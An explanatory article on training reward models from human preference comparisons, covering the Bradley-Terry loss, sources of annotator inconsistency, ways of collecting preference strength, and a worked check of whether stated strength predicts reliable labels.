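# Weighting comparisons by preference strength to make reward models robust to noisy labels

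## How reward models learn from comparisons, and how labels go wrong

A reward model gives an AI system's response to a prompt a single score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people prefer score higher, and then use the scores to train the AI system. The people who make the choices, called annotators, often contradict one another, and sometimes contradict themselves a few days later. In strength weighting, one proposed remedy, annotators also say how much better the chosen response is, and strong preferences count for more in training.

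Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as having three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. A reward model can also be used without further training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates several responses and shows the user only the one with the highest score. In both uses, the reward model stands in for the annotators' judgments, including their mistaken ones.

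### From one comparison to one training step

A comparison is one prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One response correctly explains the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. The other wrongly attributes it to quantum entanglement and is a clause longer. A published reward model scored the correct response at 4.48 and the wrong one at 4.66.

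Suppose an annotator who knows some physics picks the correct response. The reward gap is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other, here 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18. To turn a gap into a probability, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive number p and puts the chance that a judge picks item i over item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each p as e^r, where r is the score, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

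P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only the gap matters: add five to every score and no probability changes. For the cat pair σ(−0.18) is about 0.46, a little worse than a coin toss on a question with a right answer.

The Bradley-Terry loss of a comparison is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, and σ(gap) is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the gradient of the loss as (σ(gap) − 1) times the gradient of the gap. A training step therefore widens the gap with a weight of 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability the model gave to the rejected response.

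| Reward gap | Probability of the labelled choice | Loss | Push, 1 − σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a reward gap of 3 produces a gradient about twenty times as large as a pair it ranks correctly by the same gap. This is what a developer wants when the labels are correct. But if the model has correctly learned a gap of 3 and the label is reversed, the gap counts as −3, and that one wrong label has about as much influence as twenty correct ones.

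The other factor, the gradient of the gap, also varies from pair to pair. Xie and colleagues found that it grows with the distance between the two responses in the model's internal representation. Two programs that differ by one fatal bug lie close together and produce a small update even if the model ranks them wrongly, while a refusal paired with a compliant answer produces a large one. Even the plain loss therefore weights comparisons unequally, for reasons unrelated to how strongly people preferred one response over the other.

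### What a binary label leaves out

A comparison label records which response the annotator preferred, but not the preference strength, meaning how much better one response is than the other. An annotator who found the entanglement answer disqualifying therefore gives the same label as one who found it slightly worse.

Repeated labels would bring some of that back. If three in four annotators pick response A, the pushes from the agreeing and dissenting labels balance where σ(gap) = 0.75, at a gap of about 1.1. If nine in ten pick it, they balance at about 2.2. But real preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for any pair of responses, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out, so they don't show how often annotators would pick A. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public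 site that ranks language models by users' votes. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, N responses usually come with N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared only once, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons.

A reward model can learn preference strength from binary labels because it computes every score from features that responses share, rather than estimating each score separately. Suppose that across thousands of comparisons, correct answers beat wrong ones 95% of the time and bulleted answers beat plain prose 55% of the time. The fitted model will score correct answers roughly 2.9 higher than wrong ones and bulleted answers roughly 0.2 higher than plain prose, and it will apply both gaps to pairs that nobody has labelled. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim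 and colleagues, 2025), binary labels convey strength only through this generalisation between comparisons. The paper also shows that direct information about strength would let us infer preferences between responses that no annotator compared. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then they prefer B to C.

Even with unlimited comparisons, choice frequencies can fail to show how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers a recipe without a spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone prefers one without poison. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* makes this objection to the Bradley-Terry model in general, since two improvements can produce identical choice frequencies while one matters far more than the other.

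By contrast, the loss can cope with random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels once from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which left 33.6% of them different from their noiseless counterparts. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. However, the experiment used exactly the kind of noise the loss assumes, and human labels go wrong in other ways too.

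### Four sources of inconsistency

An inconsistent label is one that another annotator, or the same annotator on another occasion, would reverse. A label error is a narrower category, a label that contradicts what the annotator, or the population the model is meant to serve, prefers on reflection. Inconsistency is common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators respond inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 51 of them (68%).

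Some label noise comes from carelessness. Annotators misread, get tired, or hurry because they are paid per item. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who rated the same response, which only repeated the prompt, 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. Such slips are label errors and should get as little weight as possible. Preference strength doesn't reliably identify them, though, since an inattentive annotator can click "much better" as easily as "slightly better".

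In a near-tie, where two responses are about equally good, even a perfectly attentive person may choose either. The chance of picking the worse option falls as the difference in utility grows, a standard result in decision theory that *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states in terms of intensity. Consistent with this, annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) who went back and forth at least twice between the two responses disagreed with each other more often. When the responses are identical, there is no preference at all, yet one person in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

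The direction of a near-tie should count less than that of a clear preference, but it should still count. When people split evenly on a set of pairs, their labels are evidence that the gap between the responses is small, and a developer who discards all those pairs loses that evidence. A reported near-tie can also be wrong. A correct and an incorrect answer about Schrödinger's cat can differ by a single word, and an annotator who doesn't know the physics will report a near-tie where an expert sees a decisive error.

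Systematic bias does the most harm per label because its errors do not cancel out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data, along with drift, where an annotator's standards change over time. A derivation by Sun and colleagues shows why systematic bias is worse than noise. If each annotator judges a response by its true score plus a personal bias, and the differences between those biases are independent draws from a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. A preference for length that most annotators share breaks this independence. The errors then all point in the same direction, and more data only makes the model more confident in them.

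Ghafouri and colleagues measured one such bias. In a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Biased labels should count less, but low stated strength will not identify them, because a person who loves long answers will sincerely and consistently rate them "much better". Clearer instructions, calibration tasks and style-controlled evaluation are better tools.

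That leaves real disagreement between people, which is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. When samples of these disagreements were sorted by cause, over 75% had to do with factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, while mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise traced disagreement largely to stable habits of individual annotators, rather than to ambiguous items, which would be expected to dominate if there were a single shared truth.

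Labels of this kind should not count less just because other annotators disagree with them. They are accurate reports, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how a developer aggregates them determines which readings of a request the model can still learn from. The plain loss already handles them poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models give similar reward gaps to pairs that divide annotators and pairs on which they agree. Strength weighting could make this worse. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. If each of these pairs had only one label, the extra weight would go to the preference of whichever annotator happened to be assigned the pair.

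One cannot tell from a single label which of these processes produced it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small subset of items, rewording some, and swapping the order of responses, which helps to separate unstable answers from stable ones. These checks miss annotators who consistently apply an unusual reading of "helpful". It is also unsettled whether weighting or filtering by the results produces a better reward model.

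### The proposal and the claims it needs

Strength weighting starts from near-ties. If people seldom reverse strong preferences and often reverse weak ones, then stated strength, which annotators report on a scale such as "slightly better" to "much better", marks out the labels worth trusting. Multiplying the loss of each comparison by a number that grows with stated strength makes the trustworthy ones count for more. For this to improve a reward model, three things have to hold:

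1. Strength predicts reliability: annotators reverse their strong preferences less often than their weak ones.
2. The loss uses strength well, so that the extra information outweighs whatever the weighting distorts.
3. The gain carries over to new data.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether ten people would make the same choices when asked again. They repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones (58.6%). This suggests that stronger preferences are more reliable, but with so few people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

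It is unclear how well the loss uses preference strength. Strong preferences are often easy pairs, which the model soon ranks correctly. Tripling the push from such a pair, from about 0.05 to about 0.14, still leaves it far below the 0.50 from a pair on which the model is undecided. Weights therefore matter mainly early in training. Later, they mainly affect strong preferences that the model ranks wrongly, some of which reflect real gaps in what the model has learned, while others are errors that an annotator made with confidence.

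Generalisation is how well a reward model predicts preferences on comparisons it did not train on, including those with unfamiliar kinds of prompts, responses or annotators. Three public benchmarks recur in this work. *RewardBench* (2024) checks whether a reward model scores a chosen response above a rejected one on 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and written by people, across six domains, and typically requires the model to pick one good response out of four. RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies the length and formatting of both. On its hard setting, the wrong response has the more attractive style.

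Leading reward models now score high on benchmarks. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and 92.8 on RM-Bench. But averages can hide a bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces figures for an older and larger model from the same series, which scored 88.9 on the easy setting of RM-Bench and 42.1 on the hard one, where guessing would score 50.

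## Collecting the strength of a preference

Strength weighting requires a strength value for every comparison. A developer can ask annotators to state it, or infer it from their behaviour, such as how long they took or how often they agreed with one another. These methods differ in cost, and even more in what they measure. A high value may mean that nearly everyone would choose the same response, or that one annotator would pay several dollars for the improvement. The two often go together, but not always, as the misspelt recipe and the poisonous one show.

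### Verbal scales

The simplest way to collect the strength of a preference is to ask annotators to rate it, which takes one more click. For Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way. The lowest level doesn't distinguish annotators who are sure that the responses are almost equal from those who cannot tell which is right.

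Developers do not always use the levels they collect. Meta's team collected four levels again for Llama 3, but treated the top two as the same in training and discarded every comparison in the bottom two. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that this wastes annotators' work and any information the levels could have added.

MultiPref uses a shorter scale, with "slight" and "clear" preferences and a tie option. Four people judged each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Having only two levels of strength proved limiting when Kaufmann and colleagues tried to match each comparison with one of the other strength from the same annotator. A third of the comparisons had no match, because annotators called far more preferences slight than clear.

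*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" for each response and "about the same" in the middle. Ratings on any strength scale need screening before use, and the researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments because a response was incomplete, an annotator had failed an attention check, or the annotator's behaviour looked abnormal in some other way.

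Verbal levels such as "slightly better" and "much better" only give an order. Whoever writes the training code decides whether "much better" means three times "slightly better" or ten times. Annotators can also use the levels differently, with one choosing "much better" freely and another reserving it for cases where one response is terrible.

### Written definitions: HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) dealt with the second problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by defining each level in writing. Their annotators first rated each response separately on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of seven options. Six are grades of preference, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) through −1 and 1 (slightly better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. The seventh, "neither response is valid", is for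 pairs so bad that naming a winner is pointless, such as two answers that both give the wrong time in Singapore. Finally, annotators justified their choice in writing, in about a hundred words on average. Writing the justification probably takes longer than rating the strength.

The guidelines put the criteria in order: following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They define the three levels like this:

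| Level | When to use it | Example in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, with no difference in correctness or in following instructions | Two correct accounts of photosynthesis, one with better formatting and a few more facts |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate | Two short paragraphs on renewable energy, one of which says more about the effects of the transition |
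| Much better | One response is correct or follows every instruction and the other does not, or they differ greatly in readability | A list that had to use lower-case letters, where the worse response used capitals and got respiration wrong |

Definitions like these make strength a judgment about the kind of difference between two responses. An annotator who doesn't mind a factual slip should still rate the accurate response "much better". This ought to make the levels more comparable between people, but the rating then reflects which rule the worse response broke more than how much anyone cares. The Schrödinger's cat pair is a clear "much better" under these rules, but the annotator has to notice the error to rate it that way. The guidelines tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure of the facts, which doesn't help when an annotator is sure but wrong.

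The boundaries between levels are still imprecise. In the renewable energy example, the justification for the "better" rating is only that one could consider the first response better, which sounds more like a slight preference. Annotators are also told to prefer the shorter response if two seem equal in every other way. Some "slightly better" labels therefore reflect this rule rather than a preference, and a reward model trained on them will learn a small penalty for length. A developer may well want that penalty, given how many annotators favour long answers.

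### Combining several annotators' ratings

The vendor, Scale AI, collected ratings from three to five annotators for each task. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest together, averaged them, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks where these three ratings spanned more than two points.

If four annotators rate a task −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest ratings are −1, 2 and 3, which have a spread of 3 − (−1) = 4. This is more than two, so the task is excluded from the dataset. Without the spread rule, the average of those three ratings, 4/3, would round to 1, and the dataset would record that Response 2 was slightly better, a rating that none of the annotators gave.

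A second rule removes tasks whose average rounds to zero. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −1/3, so the rule removes the task even though two of the three annotators preferred Response 1. This happened in 22% of cases. Wang and colleagues regard such averages as too uncertain to train on, and they ended up with 7,118 pairs.

In every comparison that survives these rules, the retained ratings all favor the same response. The scale has no zero, so three ratings within two points of each other can disagree on direction only if each is −1 or 1, and the average of any such mixture rounds to zero, which removes the comparison. The full panel may still have disagreed. Ratings of −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1 produce a "slightly better" for Response 2, because the two annotators who clearly preferred Response 1 count as outliers.

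Filtering has already removed the near-ties and many of the disputes from these data, so strength weighting has less noise to correct than it would in raw labels from single annotators. The filtering also inflates the agreement statistics. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is 0.489 for the raw ratings and 0.878 for the filtered ones, but much of that rise is automatic because the filter works by deleting disagreement.

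Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, which suggests a possible position bias. Nearly three quarters of the difference comes from the lowest preference level, "slightly better" (18.5% against 14.8%). Wang and colleagues could not tell whether stronger models had written more of the second responses or annotators favoured the response they read last. A project can separate these explanations by assigning the order at random and recording it.

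The annotators had also rated each response on its own, so the dataset can be used to test whether a developer could skip the strength question and subtract one helpfulness rating from the other instead. The two measures correlate at 0.90, although the correlation must be higher because the same people gave both in one sitting. The difference of ratings is least informative for close pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined preference ratings still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences derived from separate ratings made comparatively poor training data for a Bradley-Terry model.

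### When the same words mean different things

Even with written definitions, annotators may use a scale differently from one batch of data to the next. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the same seven options to more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and collected over 40,000 comparisons with shorter justifications of 10 to 50 words. Ratings clustered around "better" in both directions on general, scientific and coding prompts, but around zero on multilingual prompts.

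The researchers offer two explanations. A different vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual prompts, and Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of user conversations. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where ratings cluster around zero. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT.

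Whatever causes these differences in average strength, a developer who multiplies the loss by stated strength will tend to give a coding comparison more weight than one in Korean or French, without having decided that coding matters more. It is worth checking the average strength for each vendor, language and task type before training, and rescaling the values if the differences seem to come from raters' habits.

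### Forced choice or ties

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. In about 8% of the written justifications, annotators still did not say which response was better, and in some of these they wrote that the two were equal. The paper also cites survey research by McCarty and Shrum (2000), who found that forced-choice ranking separated people's preferences more clearly than individual ratings did and produced fewer extreme scores. This finding supports having annotators compare responses instead of rating them one at a time, but it provides little evidence on whether a comparison should allow a tie.

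Liu and colleagues argue for keeping ties and training on them with a target probability of 0.5 (a soft label). Their experiments used labels simulated by an existing reward model. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the training pairs with ties raised accuracy on pairs from the same source, but results on RewardBench were mixed. Training on ties alone failed, as one would expect, since a model that gives every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

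A tie option is probably more useful when fewer people judge each pair. With several annotators, a forced choice loses little information, because the developer can recognize a near-tie from an even split, provided such pairs aren't filtered out. With only one annotator per pair, an indifferent person has to guess, and the guess is recorded as "slightly better", just like a real slight preference. Annotators are likely to choose the tie option often, though. In MultiPref, 26% of annotations are ties, and most training code, including that of Kaufmann and colleagues, discards ties.

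### Levels defined by how many people would agree

Developers can give a verbal level a numerical meaning by defining it as a share of the population. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would think the first response better, and "slightly worse" that 25% would. These labels cost no more to collect than those from an ordinary verbal scale, and the developer can use the percentages as soft labels without inventing a conversion.

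The method assumes that annotators' answers are unbiased, meaning that for any pair, their average equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. Suppose that share is 80%. If annotators can only answer "better", "same" or "worse", coded as 1, 0.5 and 0, the assumption holds when 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Individual answers can be far off as long as the errors cancel. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

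Annotators' errors in guessing what other people prefer, unlike those in reporting their own preferences, may not cancel out. If annotators generally overestimate how many people share their taste, every label is too extreme, and adding annotators won't help. The number also measures how many people agree, not how much the difference matters. The paper's experiments don't test the wording on people. They use simulated labels that are unbiased by construction, and the five-level version uses 80% and 20% as its intermediate values. A developer who wants to use this definition could first run a pilot in which some annotators predict the split on a few hundred pairs and a larger group votes on the same pairs.

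### Sliders

A slider replaces the levels with a continuous range. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two possible robot movements and asked them to indicate on a slider how much they preferred one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) represents the answer as a number from −1 to 1, whose sign shows which movement the person preferred and whose size shows how strongly. Wilde and colleagues' simulations and two user studies suggested that robots learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices.

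It is unclear how far this carries over to text. A robot that adapts to its owner learns from one person, so it doesn't matter if that person's 0.6 would be somebody else's 0.3. A reward model usually learns from dozens or thousands of people, so their ratings have to be on a common scale. A finer scale also doesn't make the underlying preference more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that standard practice assumes each person already has a preference for the task to capture, but some answers reflect a preference formed on the spot, or none. They describe erratic ratings even on a hundred-point scale.

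### Willingness to pay

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* measures preference strength as willingness to pay, a measure from economics. Annotators rank two responses, then enter the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, whereas a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1 out of 5. A developer can therefore, in principle, use these amounts to decide whether one large improvement on a medical question outweighs several small improvements in style. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator at every price.

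Five annotators, some undergraduates and some hired through the freelancing site Upwork, gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on prompts from two public datasets. They informally reported that each comparison took 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. Because a dollar means more to some people than to others, the researchers divided each annotator's values by that annotator's standard deviation. This makes the values comparable across annotators if they all saw a similar mix of pairs, but it would shrink the strong preferences of an annotator who happened to receive the hard cases.

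In the first of three checks on the data, the researchers plotted the normalised values and found a single smooth peak with thin tails, which suggests that pooling values from five people had not produced five separate clusters. They also treated the shape as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the peak is sharper than that of a logistic curve. That inference is weak, because the model assumes logistic noise in the choice between two given responses and does not restrict how strengths vary from pair to pair.

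Second, they randomly picked one example with a high value and one with a low value. The high one, at 6.34, compares a proper list of data structures with a response that contains only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The low one, at 0.13, compares two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which is slightly more formal and informative. Both values make sense, but two examples can only rule out gross failure.

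The third check is the most informative. The researchers trained one language model on the payments and another on plain choices, then tested how well each model's reward gaps predicted payments on held-out comparisons. Training on payments cut the squared error by 56%. The test favours the model trained on payments, though, because its training minimised this kind of error. Even if the amounts were meaningless, that model could have learned to keep its predictions close to the typical payment. A permuted-strength control, which shuffles the amounts among comparisons but keeps the direction of each preference, would show how much of the improvement comes from real information about strength.

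The protocol limits what the values mean. The payments were hypothetical, although the paper cites research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly. Some annotators instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement set at 1, and the published dataset combines both formats. Only one annotator judged each comparison in the training data, so it cannot show whether two people would value the same improvement alike. On a small separate set, annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

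### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, instead of people to make this judgment. The model receives two comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and decides in which comparison the chosen response is more clearly better. In one comparison from the worked example in its instructions, the prompt is a request for a poem about dogs, and the rejected poem is about a cat.

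The answers give an order and no units, so judges don't need to agree on what "much better" means. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of the differences between responses determines every score except for the choice of zero and unit. However, a human annotator would have to spend time reading two prompts and four responses to make a single judgment. A language model can do this reading instead, but the strength is then inferred and reflects the model's biases, such as treating responses that look different as differing in quality.

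### Response time

A timestamp costs nothing, and psychologists have a well-tested account of why it might reveal strength. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which is the difference in utility. With thresholds at +a and −a and noise of unit variance, the model gives

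P(better option chosen) = σ(2av)

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with the utility difference multiplied by 2a. The second says that easy choices are fast. With a = 1, a large difference of v = 3 takes 0.33 units of time on average, and the person picks the better option more than 99% of the time. At v = 0.5 the choice takes 0.92 units and is right 73% of the time. As v approaches zero, the time approaches 1 and the choice becomes a coin toss.

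Raw times mislead because the threshold a, which stands for caution, varies between people. Under the same formulas, a cautious annotator with a = 2 takes 0.67 units to express a clear preference of v = 3, while a hasty one with a = 0.7 takes only 0.49 to decide a tie (v = 0). A developer who pooled their times would conclude that the tie was the stronger preference. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within each annotator's work. They use only the order of the times, so they don't have to assume a particular formula.

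The other difficulty is reading time. Recorded response time includes more than deciding, and two long answers take a while to read even when the choice is obvious. In the MultiPref dataset, Kaufmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between response time and text length for the typical annotator. Response time had a correlation of only −0.05 with agreement among the four annotators, which they treated as the best available measure of true preference strength. Within a single annotator's work the correlation was −0.08, but it returned to −0.05 when they compared only texts of similar length. Longer texts also tend to produce slightly weaker preferences, which is apparently why length had supplied part of the small signal. MultiPref was a hard test because the recorded time also included giving strength ratings, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and writing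 reasons.

An annotator who clicks without reading answers every pair quickly, so a rule that treats fast answers as strong preferences would give that person's labels the greatest weight. Comparing each response time only with the same annotator's other times removes most of this problem, but not for someone who starts the day carefully and finishes it in a rush.

### Agreement among annotators

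Measuring agreement requires more annotators but no additional question. Kaufmann and colleagues compute it for MultiPref by counting a clear preference as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0. They subtract the total for one response from the total for the other and divide by the number of annotators. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. The score therefore depends on stated strength as well as the number of votes.

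Four annotators give only a rough estimate of preference strength. Suppose that three in four people would pick response A. A panel of four will be unanimous for A 32% of the time and split evenly 21% of the time, so the same level of support can look like anything from certainty to a tie. More annotators would make the estimate more precise, but each adds the cost of a full label.

That cost is the main objection, because the money spent on four labels for one pair could buy one label for each of four pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not account for this in their comparison. They trained on one randomly chosen label per comparison but computed the agreement score from all four, as a proof of concept for what a good strength signal could do. Agreement scores also give little weight to pairs on which people have firm but opposite preferences.

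### Choosing a method

A verbal scale with written definitions is a sensible default for a large project, since it adds little work to each comparison and lets the developer choose the loss later. Developers can test whether the levels mean anything by collecting repeat labels on a few hundred pairs. With any method, each person's raw answer is worth storing, along with the annotator's ID, the order of the responses and the time taken. If only the average is kept, disagreements like the one in the −3, −1, 2, 3 example can't be recovered.

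| Method | Extra cost | What a high value means | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal levels | One click | The annotator calls the difference large; spacing between levels is unknown | Large collections with a stable group of annotators |
| Verbal levels with written definitions | One click, plus training and any justification | The worse response has a more serious kind of fault | Tasks with facts and instructions to check |
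| Levels defined by population share | One click | The annotator expects most people to agree | Training with soft labels, after a pilot against real votes |
| Slider | One adjustment | The difference is large on that person's own scale | Learning from one user, or from a few with rescaling |
| Willingness to pay | 6–10% more time | The improvement is worth more to the annotator | Trade-offs between prompts of unequal importance |
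| Comparing two preferences | Reading a second comparison | This preference is stronger than the other one | Losses that need only an order, or model judges |
| Response time | None | The annotator decided quickly | Short texts and a single click, compared within each annotator |
| Agreement | One full label per extra annotator | Most people choose the same response | Test sets, and small training sets that must be reliable |

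## Checking that stated strength predicts reliable labels

Strength weighting only works if annotators reverse their strong preferences less often than their weak ones. A developer can test this before training, for a small part of the annotation budget, by having other people relabel a sample of comparisons. The developer then counts how often they reverse the first label at each strength level.

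### The relabelling check

The sample should come from the raw labels, because filters that remove disagreement also remove the reversals. It should contain about the same number of comparisons, say 200, from each strength level, since a random sample may hold very few from the rarer levels. The second annotator must not see the first label. The order of the two responses should be random for each person, because a shared habit of picking the first one makes two people agree for a reason unrelated to the responses. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which of two story summaries was more like a third, and showed everyone the two candidates in the same order. Annotators picked the first one in about 58% of cases.

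The developer then groups the comparisons by the first annotator's stated strength alone. Averaging the two ratings first would make the check circular. If one person rates Response 1 "much better" and the other rates Response 2 "much better", the average is zero, so a disagreement between two strong preferences would be counted as a weak preference. A tie from the second annotator is not a reversal and needs its own column.

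### From agreement to error rates

When two labels disagree, one of them is wrong, but the developer can't tell which. Suppose that each label is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the other. The two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 58% therefore implies that 30% of labels are wrong, agreement of 74.5% implies 15%, and agreement of 90.5% implies 5%. The estimate is rough when agreement is low. With 200 relabelled comparisons, a measured agreement of 58% is consistent with true agreement of about 51% to 65%, and therefore an error rate of about 23% to 42%.

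Hatzel and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to their own data. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%, which by the formula means that 21% of labels are wrong. After allowing for the position bias, the researchers estimated that annotators were right 78% of the time. They expected a label that two annotators agreed on to be right almost 92% of the time.

The formula depends on four assumptions, and each can fail in a predictable direction.

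- **There is one right answer.** If 80% of people prefer response A as a matter of taste, two of them agree 68% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 20%, although nobody made a mistake.
- **Errors are independent.** Shared biases raise agreement and make labels look better than they are. In the worst case the formula picks the wrong solution, because 1 − e solves the equation as well as e does. If 70% of annotators fall for the same false answer, they agree 58% of the time, exactly as they would if only 30% fell for it.
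- **All comparisons at a level are equally hard.** Suppose annotators never err on half of the comparisons and err 40% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is 20%, but agreement is 76%, from which the formula gives 14%. Hatzel and colleagues accordingly call their estimate for the whole dataset, 89% correct labels, an upper bound.
- **Both annotators are equally accurate.** If the second labels come from a trusted panel with a known error rate f, the first annotator's error rate is (1 − a − f) / (1 − 2f). An annotator who agrees 80% of the time with a panel that is wrong 5% of the time has an error rate of about 17%.

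### What weighting gains and costs

Take 1,000 comparisons with the three error rates above, and weights of 1, 2 and 3.

| Stated strength | Comparisons | Error rate | Wrong labels | Weight | Total weight | Weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 500 | 30% | 150 | 1 | 500 | 150 |
| Clear | 300 | 15% | 45 | 2 | 600 | 90 |
| Strong | 200 | 5% | 10 | 3 | 600 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 20.5% | 205 | | 1,700 | 270 |

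Without weights, wrong labels make up 20.5% of the data. With them, they make up 270/1,700, or 15.9%, of the total weight.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 1,700² / 3,500, or about 826. Weighting therefore reduces precision as much as discarding about 174 comparisons would.

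We can compare the gain from weighting with its cost by treating each comparison as a vote, in which a wrong label cancels a right one. The data are then worth roughly (correct weight − wrong weight)² / (sum of squared weights) error-free comparisons. This comes to 590² / 1,000, or about 348, for the unweighted data and 1,160² / 3,500, or about 384, for the weighted data, a gain of 10%. Even the best possible weights, proportional to 1 − 2e, would only raise the figure to 389. In this example, a developer who could afford 13% more labels would therefore do better to buy them than to add weights.

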